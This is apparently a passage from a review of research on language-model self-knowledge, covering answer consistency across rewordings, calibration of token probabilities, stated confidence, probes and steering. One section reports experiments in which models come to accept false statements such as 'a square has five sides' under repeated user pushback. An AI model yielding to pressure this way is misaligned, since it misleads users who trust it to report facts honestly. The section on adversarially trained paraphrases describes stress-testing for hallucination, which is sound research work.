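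Faghih and colleagues also measured the share of questions that a model got right under at least one wording. For some models, this was about 30 percentage points higher than under the original wording. They interpret the gap as knowledge the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve. Some of the gap must be luck, because a model that guesses is more likely to be right at least once if it gets more tries. They then had models write their own paraphrases before answering, and on SimpleQA the share of correct answers rose for six of seven models. For GPT-3.5 it rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but the share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined to answer far less often. Among the questions it answered, accuracy fell from 19% to 15%.

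Some paraphrases are more likely than others to make a model answer wrongly. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write such paraphrases, rewarding it when a paraphrase kept a question's meaning and led another model to a wrong answer. They tested the paraphrases on questions that each target model had first answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual queries, a single paraphrase made GPT-5 answer wrongly 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five did so for 26% of questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the target model during training, the figures were 40% and 87%.

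If GPT-5's failures on the five paraphrases had been independent, it would have answered at least one paraphrase wrongly for about 41% of the questions it originally got right. The actual figure was 26%, so the failures clustered on certain questions. This mildly supports the idea that unstable answers indicate where the model is weak.

But the first answer to every one of these questions was correct, so any change of substance could only make it worse. A lucky guess is likely to be wrong on the next attempt whether or not anyone rewords the question. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports that researchers gave ChatGPT more than 700 scientific claims, ten times each in identical words, and that for several claims it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. If they had used ten different wordings, they might have attributed the inconsistency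 to the wording.

### Whether stable answers are more often right

How often answers change does not by itself show which answers to trust. Suppose Models C and D each answer 100 questions, get 80 right in the original wording, and give the same answer to every paraphrase for 80 of the questions.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of 80 stable answers | 72 (90%) | 64 (80%) |
| Right, out of 20 unstable answers | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |
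| AUROC of stability | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Models C and D have the same accuracy and change their answers equally often. But rewording a question helps a user identify answers to be wary of only with Model C. Neither Faghih and colleagues' headline figures nor Yu and colleagues' error rates are enough to distinguish these cases.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, measured the difference for 16 models on six benchmarks. They put a neutral sentence on the same topic before the question, without changing the question. For example, a subtraction problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace began with "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." They collected 30 answers without such sentences and 30 with them, and measured how far the answers had shifted.

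Their score, cross-contextual consistency or C3, is 1 minus the distance between the two sets of answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of answers within each set with the similarity between the sets. In the simplest case, where two answers either match or don't, its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \sum_a (p_a - p'_a)^2$$

where $p_a$ and $p'_a$ are the shares of answer $a$ without and with the added sentences. If Canberra falls from 90% to 60% and Sydney rises from 10% to 40%, the result is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$.

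Wu and colleagues compared C3 with ordinary sample agreement and with agreement across paraphrases, a method they credit to Portillo Wightman and colleagues (2023). These are the AUROCs for separating correct answers from incorrect ones, averaged over the 16 models:

| Benchmark | Same wording repeated | Paraphrases | Added sentences (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
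| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (facts in long texts) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

Stable answers were more often right on all six benchmarks, with each of the three methods. But paraphrasing the question did slightly worse than repeating it on every benchmark. This is some evidence against the view that rewording is the better test. If dependence on wording were such a good sign of error, paraphrasing should have done better on at least one benchmark.

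C3 did better in every comparison, by 0.015 to 0.079, and Wu and colleagues report that it generally tracked correctness better in larger Llama and Mistral models. They attribute C3's advantage to the change of context, but part of it could come from having more data. C3 uses two batches of 30 answers, so plain repetition had less data unless it also used 60.

The other possibility is that C3 partly measures ordinary randomness. By definition, steady guessing should not lower C3. A model that divides its answers evenly between Canberra and Sydney, both with and without the added sentence, should get a perfect score. In practice, two batches of 30 random answers differ by chance, and they differ more when the answers are spread out. The measured score therefore probably falls when a model guesses, as sample agreement does. That would make C3 a better predictor, but for a reason that has little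 to do with context.

### When the paraphrase asks something else

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results from paraphrases to changes in meaning. "Did Chile beat Peru?" and "Did Peru beat Chile?" use the same words but need opposite answers. A paraphrasing program that treated the two questions as equivalent would record a model as unstable for correctly answering them differently.

Faghih and colleagues used their filters to address this objection, and then had people check about 1,250 of the surviving pairs. Depending on the dataset, the annotators agreed that the questions in 92% to 98% of the pairs had exactly the same meaning. Even a small error rate matters when each question has several paraphrases. If 5% of paraphrases are faulty, a question with five paraphrases has a 23% chance of having at least one faulty one.

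On GSM8K, all thirteen models had lower average accuracy across the wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The models may have seen the published wording in training, but faulty paraphrases would also produce a drop of this size. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wording and 89.7% on average across wordings, but 93.6% when Faghih and colleagues took the most common grade for each question. This suggests that many questions each had one or two wrong answers, as one would expect if a few paraphrases had lost a detail.

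Faghih and colleagues reply that a stricter check with several judges left their conclusions unchanged. Faulty paraphrases should also affect strong models as well as weak ones, yet in their table the share of GSM8K questions with mixed grades ranged from 15% for GPT-4.1 to 48% for Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the weakest model's instability must therefore come from the model itself. It is still unclear whether the same is true of GPT-4.1.

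Paraphrasing a question can change its meaning. Adding a sentence before the original question avoids this problem, as long as the sentence doesn't hint at the answer. Wu and colleagues checked separately that the sentences they added stayed on topic and didn't systematically raise or lower accuracy.

### Pushback from the user

A user can also test an answer by objecting to it. The newspaper Financial Express describes such an experiment, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026 by Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated them to seven models, in some cases 50 times in the same conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 at first. After 50 repetitions it accepted 18, and in 34 of the 100 sequences it switched between accepting and rejecting the statement.

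Under repeated exposure, models affirmed between about 0.08% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 12.3% (GPT-3.5) of false statements. These are old models, and the newer ones among them did much better. The researchers also showed some of the models their own mistaken replies in new conversations. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected every mistake. They could recognize the errors but had made them because of the pressure of the earlier conversation.

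Pushing back on a model's answer is a poor substitute for rewording the question. A model that gives up a correct answer under pressure fails the test because it is too agreeable, even though its original answer was correct, while a model that defends a wrong answer against a user who knows better passes. An objection is also evidence, unlike a change in the order of the options, so a model should sometimes change its answer in response.

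### The same questions every day

When most people ask a chatbot the same question again, they usually do so on another day. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested this systematically in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026). Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For this first report, they graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand for consistency, factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility.

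Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. According to the report, several of them said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others when asked when England last won a major football trophy. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

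Asking the same question every day can expose an error like this, but a changed answer can have several causes. The answer may vary at random, the company may have updated the model, or a chatbot that searches the web may have found a different page. Sometimes the correct answer itself changes, and a model that repeats its old answer is then wrong. DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September 2026, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

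The version of the model matters as well, because without a record of it nobody can tell whether a changed answer comes from an inconsistent model or a different one. After an earlier Full Fact trial, Google objected that the charity had used "out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel", and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them there. Full Fact explained that outsiders can't tell which version people are using in apps, so it had sampled three.

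### Errors that survive every wording

The most serious objection to testing by rewording is that a model can learn a falsehood so well that it repeats it however the question is worded. The time-zone example above is invented, but Flouro and Chadwick give a real one. They asked Qwen3-0.6B for the largest planet in ten different wordings. The original model gave Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and other answers, with a paraphrase consistency of 0.20. The compressed model scored 0.60 because it answered "the largest planet is the sun" six times out of ten. They conclude that nobody should try to improve stability without also measuring accuracy.

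Wu and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They averaged C3 and accuracy over the 16 models for each test item, then split the items at the median of each measure. Items with high stability and low accuracy, which they call "biased", formed a significant cluster in the high-school statistics questions. Changing the context can't expose an error that a model makes in every context. C3 also had its lowest AUROC, 0.597, on this benchmark.

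Advocates of rewording don't deny this. They claim that rewording removes one class of errors, those that depend on irrelevant details, and that a user who has ruled these out is better off. That is fair, but in Wu and colleagues' results, repeating the question in the same words does about as well as paraphrasing it.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a case where consistency and reliability went in opposite directions. They changed the model's role instead of the wording. A model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then have to solve its own version. Or it might produce an example of a concept and then judge whether the example is valid. Generator-evaluator agreement is the share of such pairs in which the second response fits the first. Because a coin-flipper would agree with itself half the time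 on yes-or-no judgments, they rescale the raw rate $C$ by the rate expected from chance, $p$:

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - p}{1 - p}$$

Adjusting for chance turns 75% raw agreement on a yes-or-no test into a score of 0.5. Across ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, adjusted agreement averaged 0.89 when a model judged a single example it had produced, and 0.60 when it judged a list of examples.

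Mancoridis and Hitzig then tested models on clinical cases in which physicians had confirmed model errors. Models with higher generator-evaluator agreement reproduced *more* of these errors, even after adjustment for scores on ordinary benchmarks. A system that has such a model check its own medical advice could therefore run smoothly while approving mistakes.

Ten models is a small sample for a correlation, and the pattern is mainly a comparison between models. It is a good reason not to choose a medical model based on its consistency, but it doesn't show that a given model's more stable answers are less likely to be right. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a model's more stable answers were more likely to be right on every benchmark.

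## The case that models can estimate whether they are right

Repeating or rewording a question gives only indirect evidence that an answer is correct, because it compares a model's answers with each other and not with the facts. There might be a more direct signal if what a model computes while answering differs between right and wrong answers. Such a difference might show up in the model's probabilities, in what it writes about its confidence, or in its internal state. The way developers train language models gives some reason to expect such a difference.

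### What training to predict text rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each token of a huge collection of texts. The penalty for each prediction, called the log loss, is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 90% and 4.61 for a probability of 1%. The training program adjusts the model to make these penalties smaller.

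Suppose that a certain token comes next in a fraction $p$ of similar contexts. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the expected penalty for giving it probability $q$ is

$$L(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q), \qquad \frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is zero only at $q = p$, so log loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule. With $p = 0.7$, the expected penalty is 0.61 for stating 70%, 0.69 for stating 50% and 1.39 for stating 99%, so extreme overconfidence incurs about twice the penalty of stating 50%.

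The training loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match what people write, whether or not it is true. If 70% of the texts that name a capital for Australia named Sydney, the model would minimize its loss by giving "Sydney" a probability of 70%.

A model's token probabilities can be calibrated even when its confidence in whole answers is not. In a multiple-choice question the answer is one token, such as "C", so that token's probability is the model's confidence in the answer. But a model can answer an open question with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and its confidence in Paris is the total probability of all these strings. A model with exactly the right probability for every string would also have the right totals. Real models only approximate this, and good calibration averaged over all tokens can hide large errors on the few that state the fact. Suppose a model writes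 ten-token answers and gives each token 90%. If the nine tokens of phrasing are right 93.3% of the time and the one that states the fact is right 60% of the time, the average is 90%. The token probabilities look perfectly calibrated, yet the model is overconfident by 30 points about the fact.

### Calibration over meanings

Even so, calibration seems to extend to whole answers in many cases. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample answers at temperature 1, group them by meaning, and define semantic confidence as the largest group's share of the samples.

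Their argument starts from a model that isn't calibrated. Suppose that on some set of questions the largest group has probability $c = 0.7$, but the reference answer falls in it only a fraction $a = 0.6$ of the time. One could improve the model's predictions by multiplying the probability of every answer in the largest group by $e^t$, with $t$ negative, and rescaling so that the total is 1 again. The expected log loss changes by

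$$\Delta(t) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^t) - a\,t$$

and the slope at $t = 0$ is $c - a$. Unless confidence equals accuracy, a small step in one direction lowers the loss. Here the best choice of $t$ brings the group's probability down to 0.6 and saves 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version: a model has perfect calibration of this kind exactly when no adjustment based on its semantic confidence can lower its loss.

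It is harder to say whether pretraining finds such adjustments, especially when the gains are this small. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it does if the adjustment is easy for the model to learn. A model writes from left to right, so to make Paris-type answers less likely it has to lower the probability of the first tokens that lead to them. To do so, it needs to forecast, before it writes anything, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings, but it doesn't need to know the correct answer. Such a forecast is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but implausible for a long calculation, where the result depends on working that the model hasn't yet done.

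The account predicts that base models, which have had only pretraining, will be calibrated over meanings when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, or after post-training that uses a different kind of reward.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 answers to each question from two mathematics sets and two factual sets. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with less than a billion parameters. When base models reasoned in writing about GSM8K problems, they became underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality.

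The researchers also tested the forecasting condition. For five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to produce the final answer straight from the question, copying the mix of answers the model itself would give. The settings where the add-on learned this well were also the ones with low calibration error. The add-on did badly where the model normally reasoned in writing, and with the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

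This is good evidence that, on ordinary questions, the level of agreement among a base model's answers can be read as the probability that the shared answer is right. But only the link between calibration and loss has a full proof. The theory also requires the questions to resemble the training data, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect different behaviour on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where a user would particularly want a warning. This measure of confidence also depends on comparing 50 answers. To get a figure from one reply, somebody has to ask the model for it or train a program to extract it.

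### Asking whether an answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), was the first large study of asking models whether their answers are right. It tested models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, most of which had no post-training. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and worsened calibration, and the models chose it too rarely even after seeing examples. Ranking the listed options was evidently easier for them than judging whether any was right.

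P(True) requires the second kind of judgement. Kadavath and colleagues computed it for the models' own answers in trivia, story completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and Python programming. Without worked examples, the scores were poorly calibrated and clustered near 50%. Adding twenty examples corrected much of the miscalibration but did less to help the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

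Models of every size were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were their own than when they came from a smaller model. This is expected, since a model's own mistakes are answers to which it assigns a fairly high probability.

Showing the model five of its own samples before asking it to judge one of them improved the results on short answers. In Kadavath and colleagues' example, the prompt lists "Thomas Jefferson" twice and three other names once each, and the model then judges whether "James Monroe" was the third US president. The prompt contains a rough measure of how much the samples agree, so this version of P(True) isn't independent of sample agreement. The extra samples helped less with programs and word problems, where matching answers are harder to spot.

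Answers with P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

### Confidence in words

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested the stated confidence of chat models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA. They also asked the models for four guesses, each with a probability, because psychologists had found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

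They report that the stated numbers were often better calibrated than the models' "conditional probabilities". They estimated these probabilities from ten sampled answers per question, since most of the companies didn't release token probabilities. The comparison was therefore between stated numbers and sample agreement.

| | ECE, agreement | ECE, stated (four guesses) | AUC, agreement | AUC, stated (four guesses) |
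|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.959 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.619 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.915 | 0.814 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.372 | 0.418 | 0.377 |

The AUC in the table is the average accuracy of the answers kept as the confidence threshold varies. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on overall accuracy as well as on ranking, and higher is better. For GPT-4, stated confidence greatly reduced the calibration error but clearly improved the AUC only on TruthfulQA. For Claude 1, the AUC was worse on all three datasets. Llama-2-70B-chat also gave mixed results. The gain was therefore mainly in the size of the confidence values, which a developer could also correct afterwards.

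When Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 choose from phrases such as "almost certain", it chose markedly less confident ones on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets. Its stated confidence was therefore lower on questions it tended to get wrong, but by far too little. With a single guess, its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.350. All these models are from 2023.

A developer can also train a model to state its confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, did this with GPT-3 and about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. They divided the problems into types, measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type, and trained it to write that accuracy after its answer. If it solved 59% of the problems of one type, they trained it to write "59%" for every problem of that type, whether its answer was right or wrong.

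They then tested it on two new kinds of problem. One set had questions with many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208?", and GPT-3 did far better on these than on the training problems (median accuracy 65% against 21%). A model that had only memorized its usual confidence would have been much too pessimistic on these questions. The other set used multiplication and division.

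| Brier score (lower is better) | Many correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best on the first set, but on the second it was worse than token probability and no better than a constant. Lin and colleagues also found that the confidence words could be arbitrary. Five ordinary names, such as "john" and "sam", worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 had learned to use the words to represent its success rate, and their everyday meaning did not help.

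Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, were less successful with natural phrases. After they trained GPT-3 to hedge with expressions like "I think", its hedged answers were right 74% of the time and its unhedged ones 83%. When they trained it to add expressions of certainty instead, its answers were right 79% of the time with or without them.

### Readouts trained on right and wrong answers

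A researcher with access to a model's internals can bypass its words altogether. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these. In the simplest kind, with activations $h$ and learned weights $w$ and $b$,

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researcher fits the probe's weights using answers already marked right or wrong, then tests the probe on other questions. If the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones on those questions, the model's activations contain information that predicts correctness.

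Lin and colleagues fitted an early probe to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a version of GPT-3 uses to represent a piece of text, in this case a question and its answer. On multiplication and division, the probe had a Brier score of 0.140 (lower is better), compared with 0.177 for a formula that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On the questions with many correct answers, the probe did worse than the formula, scoring 0.312 to the formula's 0.297. Lin and colleagues call the evidence that GPT-3 already had relevant features before they trained it "tentative", which seems fair.

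Kadavath and colleagues trained a more ambitious predictor, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", which uses only the question to estimate the chance that the model's answer will be right. They sampled 30 of the model's answers to each training question, marked them right or wrong, and trained an extra output of the model on the results. For the table below, they counted a question as known if more than half of the model's answers were right.

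| AUROC / Brier score of P(IK), 52-billion-parameter model | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

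A predictor trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was more than four times that of the predictor also trained on arithmetic. On story completion, it gave low scores to almost everything, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Transfer improved with model size, but such a predictor will probably need at least recalibration when used on a new kind of question.

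P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although its training questions had no background material. For an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Hints for word problems generally raised it too, but misleading hints partly distorted it.

A successful readout may detect only that a question is hard. Suppose a model always multiplies one-digit numbers correctly and always fails on four-digit ones. A probe that detects the length of the numbers will have an AUROC of 1, even if nothing in the model evaluates its answers. The probe would still help decide which answers to check, but detecting difficulty is a much weaker kind of self-knowledge than the title of Kadavath and colleagues' paper suggests.

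To test this objection, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions that only A answered correctly and 40.8% on those that only B did. Model B's averages were 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on A's. So P(IK) did reflect what each model had learned, but the difference was only about six points. They then trained predictors of A's success starting from each model, and the one built from B did as well as the one built from A (AUROC 0.863 for both). For predicting B's success, starting from B helped a little (0.872 against 0.846). P(IK) seems to have mostly measured how hard the questions were for both models.

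To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the whole model along with the new output, so that training may have created some of the information about correctness. A probe on unchanged activations avoids this problem, but in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, a classifier trained on internal states did much worse than semantic entropy. A model may contain good information about correctness, but that result gives no reason to assume that a probe will extract it better than repeated sampling does.

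### Whether the model uses the information

Reasoning models offer a natural test because they must repeatedly either stop or keep checking. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, cite Zhang and colleagues (2025) and Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that probes can predict an answer's accuracy before the written reasoning ends, and used them to cut the reasoning short. In those cases an outside program acts on this information, which the model itself may not use.

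Testing whether a signal affects a model's own behaviour requires changing the signal and observing the result. Cheng and colleagues ran this test on three open reasoning models of 32 billion parameters. The models typically proposed an answer about eight times before finishing, although around 87% of their responses contained only one distinct answer. At each proposal, the researchers added a sentence that the model had to complete with a confidence rating from 0 to 9. They averaged the activations separately for high and low ratings, and took the difference between the averages as a "confidence direction".

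Adding this direction to the activations made the models less likely to continue with a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm", and subtracting it made them more likely to. In Qwen 3 32B, adding it lowered the probability of such a word by 22 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 42. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding the direction from the point where a model proposed an answer partway through its response, the three models wrote 1,323 fewer tokens on average and proposed about four fewer answers, with little loss of accuracy.

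So an internal signal related to confidence can influence whether a model keeps checking. But Cheng and colleagues fitted the direction to the confidence the models stated, not to whether their answers were right, so their experiment doesn't show whether a signal that tracks correctness has the same effect. It also doesn't prove that the signal normally determines when a model stops, because they altered the activations artificially.

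A model can also know an answer without reporting that it does. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly answered "lignite" when asked for the type of coal that is brown and fibrous, but claimed not to know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another example, the model admitted it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Extra training made its responses consistent in both cases. The examples illustrate a training method, so they don't show how common such mismatches are.

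## The case that stated confidence does not measure correctness

A model can hold information about whether its answer is right and still write a confidence figure that does not reflect it. Sceptics about stated confidence think this usually happens. In their view, a model that writes "90%" may be imitating the way people talk about confidence, or signalling commitment to its answer. The figure could then correlate somewhat with accuracy without being an estimate of it.

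### High, round numbers

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong, Hu and colleagues asked five models to answer eight sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to law, and to state their confidence as a percentage. Most of the percentages were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people express confidence in the training data.

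| Average over eight question sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

Better prompts reduced the calibration error much more than they improved the ranking. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step about the GSM8K word problems, it got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, even though its confidence, like Model A's, was the same for right and wrong answers.

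On GSM8K, agreement among five sampled answers distinguished GPT-3.5's correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than its stated confidence did. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.548 for stated confidence.

These are old models, but small recent ones also express very high confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

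Still, a model's stated confidence might be a poor estimate of its chance of being right. To show that it measures something else, sceptics need to say what that is and test for it.

### Confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. The experiment, run at Google DeepMind, has three steps:

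1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate request, it sees the question and its answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be correct on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Nothing in this request mentions a later decision.
3. It sees the question and its answer again, and chooses between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. The prompt warns that some questions have no correct option and that it is "better to be safe than sorry".

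Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B first did this without written reasoning. They answered science questions from MMLU-Pro and multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, giving eight combinations of model and question set. Kumaran also recorded a token-level score, the probability of the chosen option after an adjustment fitted on other questions.

For each score, Kumaran computed one AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones and another for separating the answers the model later gave from those it withheld. The "decision–truth gap" is the second AUROC minus the first.

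| | Rating in words | Token-level score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness (range) | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Decision–truth gap (median) | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| AUROC for correctness, after removing what the two scores share (median) | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AUROC for abstention, after removing what the two scores share (median) | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The gap alone is weak evidence that stated confidence does not measure correctness, as Kumaran points out. Suppose a model rates half its answers at 90% and half at 60%, and is right at exactly those rates. If it withholds every answer it rates below 75%, its ratings predict abstention perfectly (an AUROC of 1) but predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70. The gap is 0.30, more than twice the median in the table, even though the ratings are perfectly calibrated.

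Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that the token-level score could explain. With $v_i$ as the rating of answer $i$ and $\ell_i$ as its token-level score, one fits a straight line and keeps the remainder:

$$r_i = v_i - (\alpha + \beta\,\ell_i)$$

The residual $r_i$ is the part of the rating that the token probabilities don't explain. If the ratings contained additional information about correctness, $r_i$ should be higher for right answers. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, but it still predicted abstention. When Kumaran instead removed the part of the token-level score that the rating explained, the remainder predicted both correctness and abstention.

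The gap also appeared in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. However, the token-level score was a poor standard of comparison for these models. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compute both, the written rating was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Kumaran then looked at Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before the model had received the request to commit or abstain. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. One would expect some difference whatever the rating means, because the model computes its decision from its own activations, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

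The steering test went further by changing the activations. Like Cheng and colleagues, Kumaran derived a direction from the difference between activations at high and low ratings. Kumaran then derived a second direction from the token-level scores in the same way, and removed the part the two shared from the rating direction. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remainder made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it normally abstained on only about 15% of questions. So the state behind the rating can influence whether the model abstains. But Gemma 4 had already given its answers, so the test couldn't show whether that state tracks correctness.

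*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, in four models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than calibrated token-level confidence did. Stated confidence still improved predictions of when the model would abstain.

### Commitment or a mistaken estimate

Stated confidence can be driven by commitment and still correlate with correctness, because models tend to withhold wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a rating did nothing but announce the coming decision, high for answers the model will give and low for answers it will withhold. If the model withholds a share $a_w$ of its wrong answers and $a_r$ of its right ones, the rating's AUROC for correctness is

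$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_w - a_r)$$

In Kumaran's eight combinations, the difference $a_w - a_r$ ranged from 2.8 to 22.4 percentage points. Such a rating would therefore have an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61. The real ratings did only slightly better, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.65. A modest correlation with correctness therefore does not rule out the commitment account.

But these results also fit a model that estimates correctness imperfectly. Suppose it forms an internal estimate that combines the evidence in its token probabilities with some error, and uses this estimate both to rate its answer and to decide whether to give it. Subtracting the token evidence from the rating leaves the error, which predicts the decision because the decision used it, but doesn't predict correctness. Kumaran's analysis assumes that a noisy estimate of correctness would leave a remainder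 unrelated to the decision. That holds if the noise enters only when the model writes its rating, but not if the estimate behind the decision already contains the error. The steering results don't rule out this explanation either, since lowering an internal estimate of correctness would also make a model abstain more.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter could change the stakes *before* asking for the rating. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points and abstaining earns nothing. With a chance $p$ of being right, answering is worthwhile when

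$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A model with a 70% chance of being right should answer if a mistake loses one point and abstain if it loses nine. The model's stated confidence should be about 70% in both cases if it estimates correctness, but should fall with the larger penalty if it expresses readiness to commit. Kumaran tried a more neutral abstention prompt and the gap remained, but the models saw that prompt only after they had given their ratings.

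Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics problems. One format had explicit, fixed stakes. A model could answer or pass, and it gained one point for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only above 67% confidence. In another format, the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Of 15,000 such ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 26.8% of those same questions when a wrong answer lost points.

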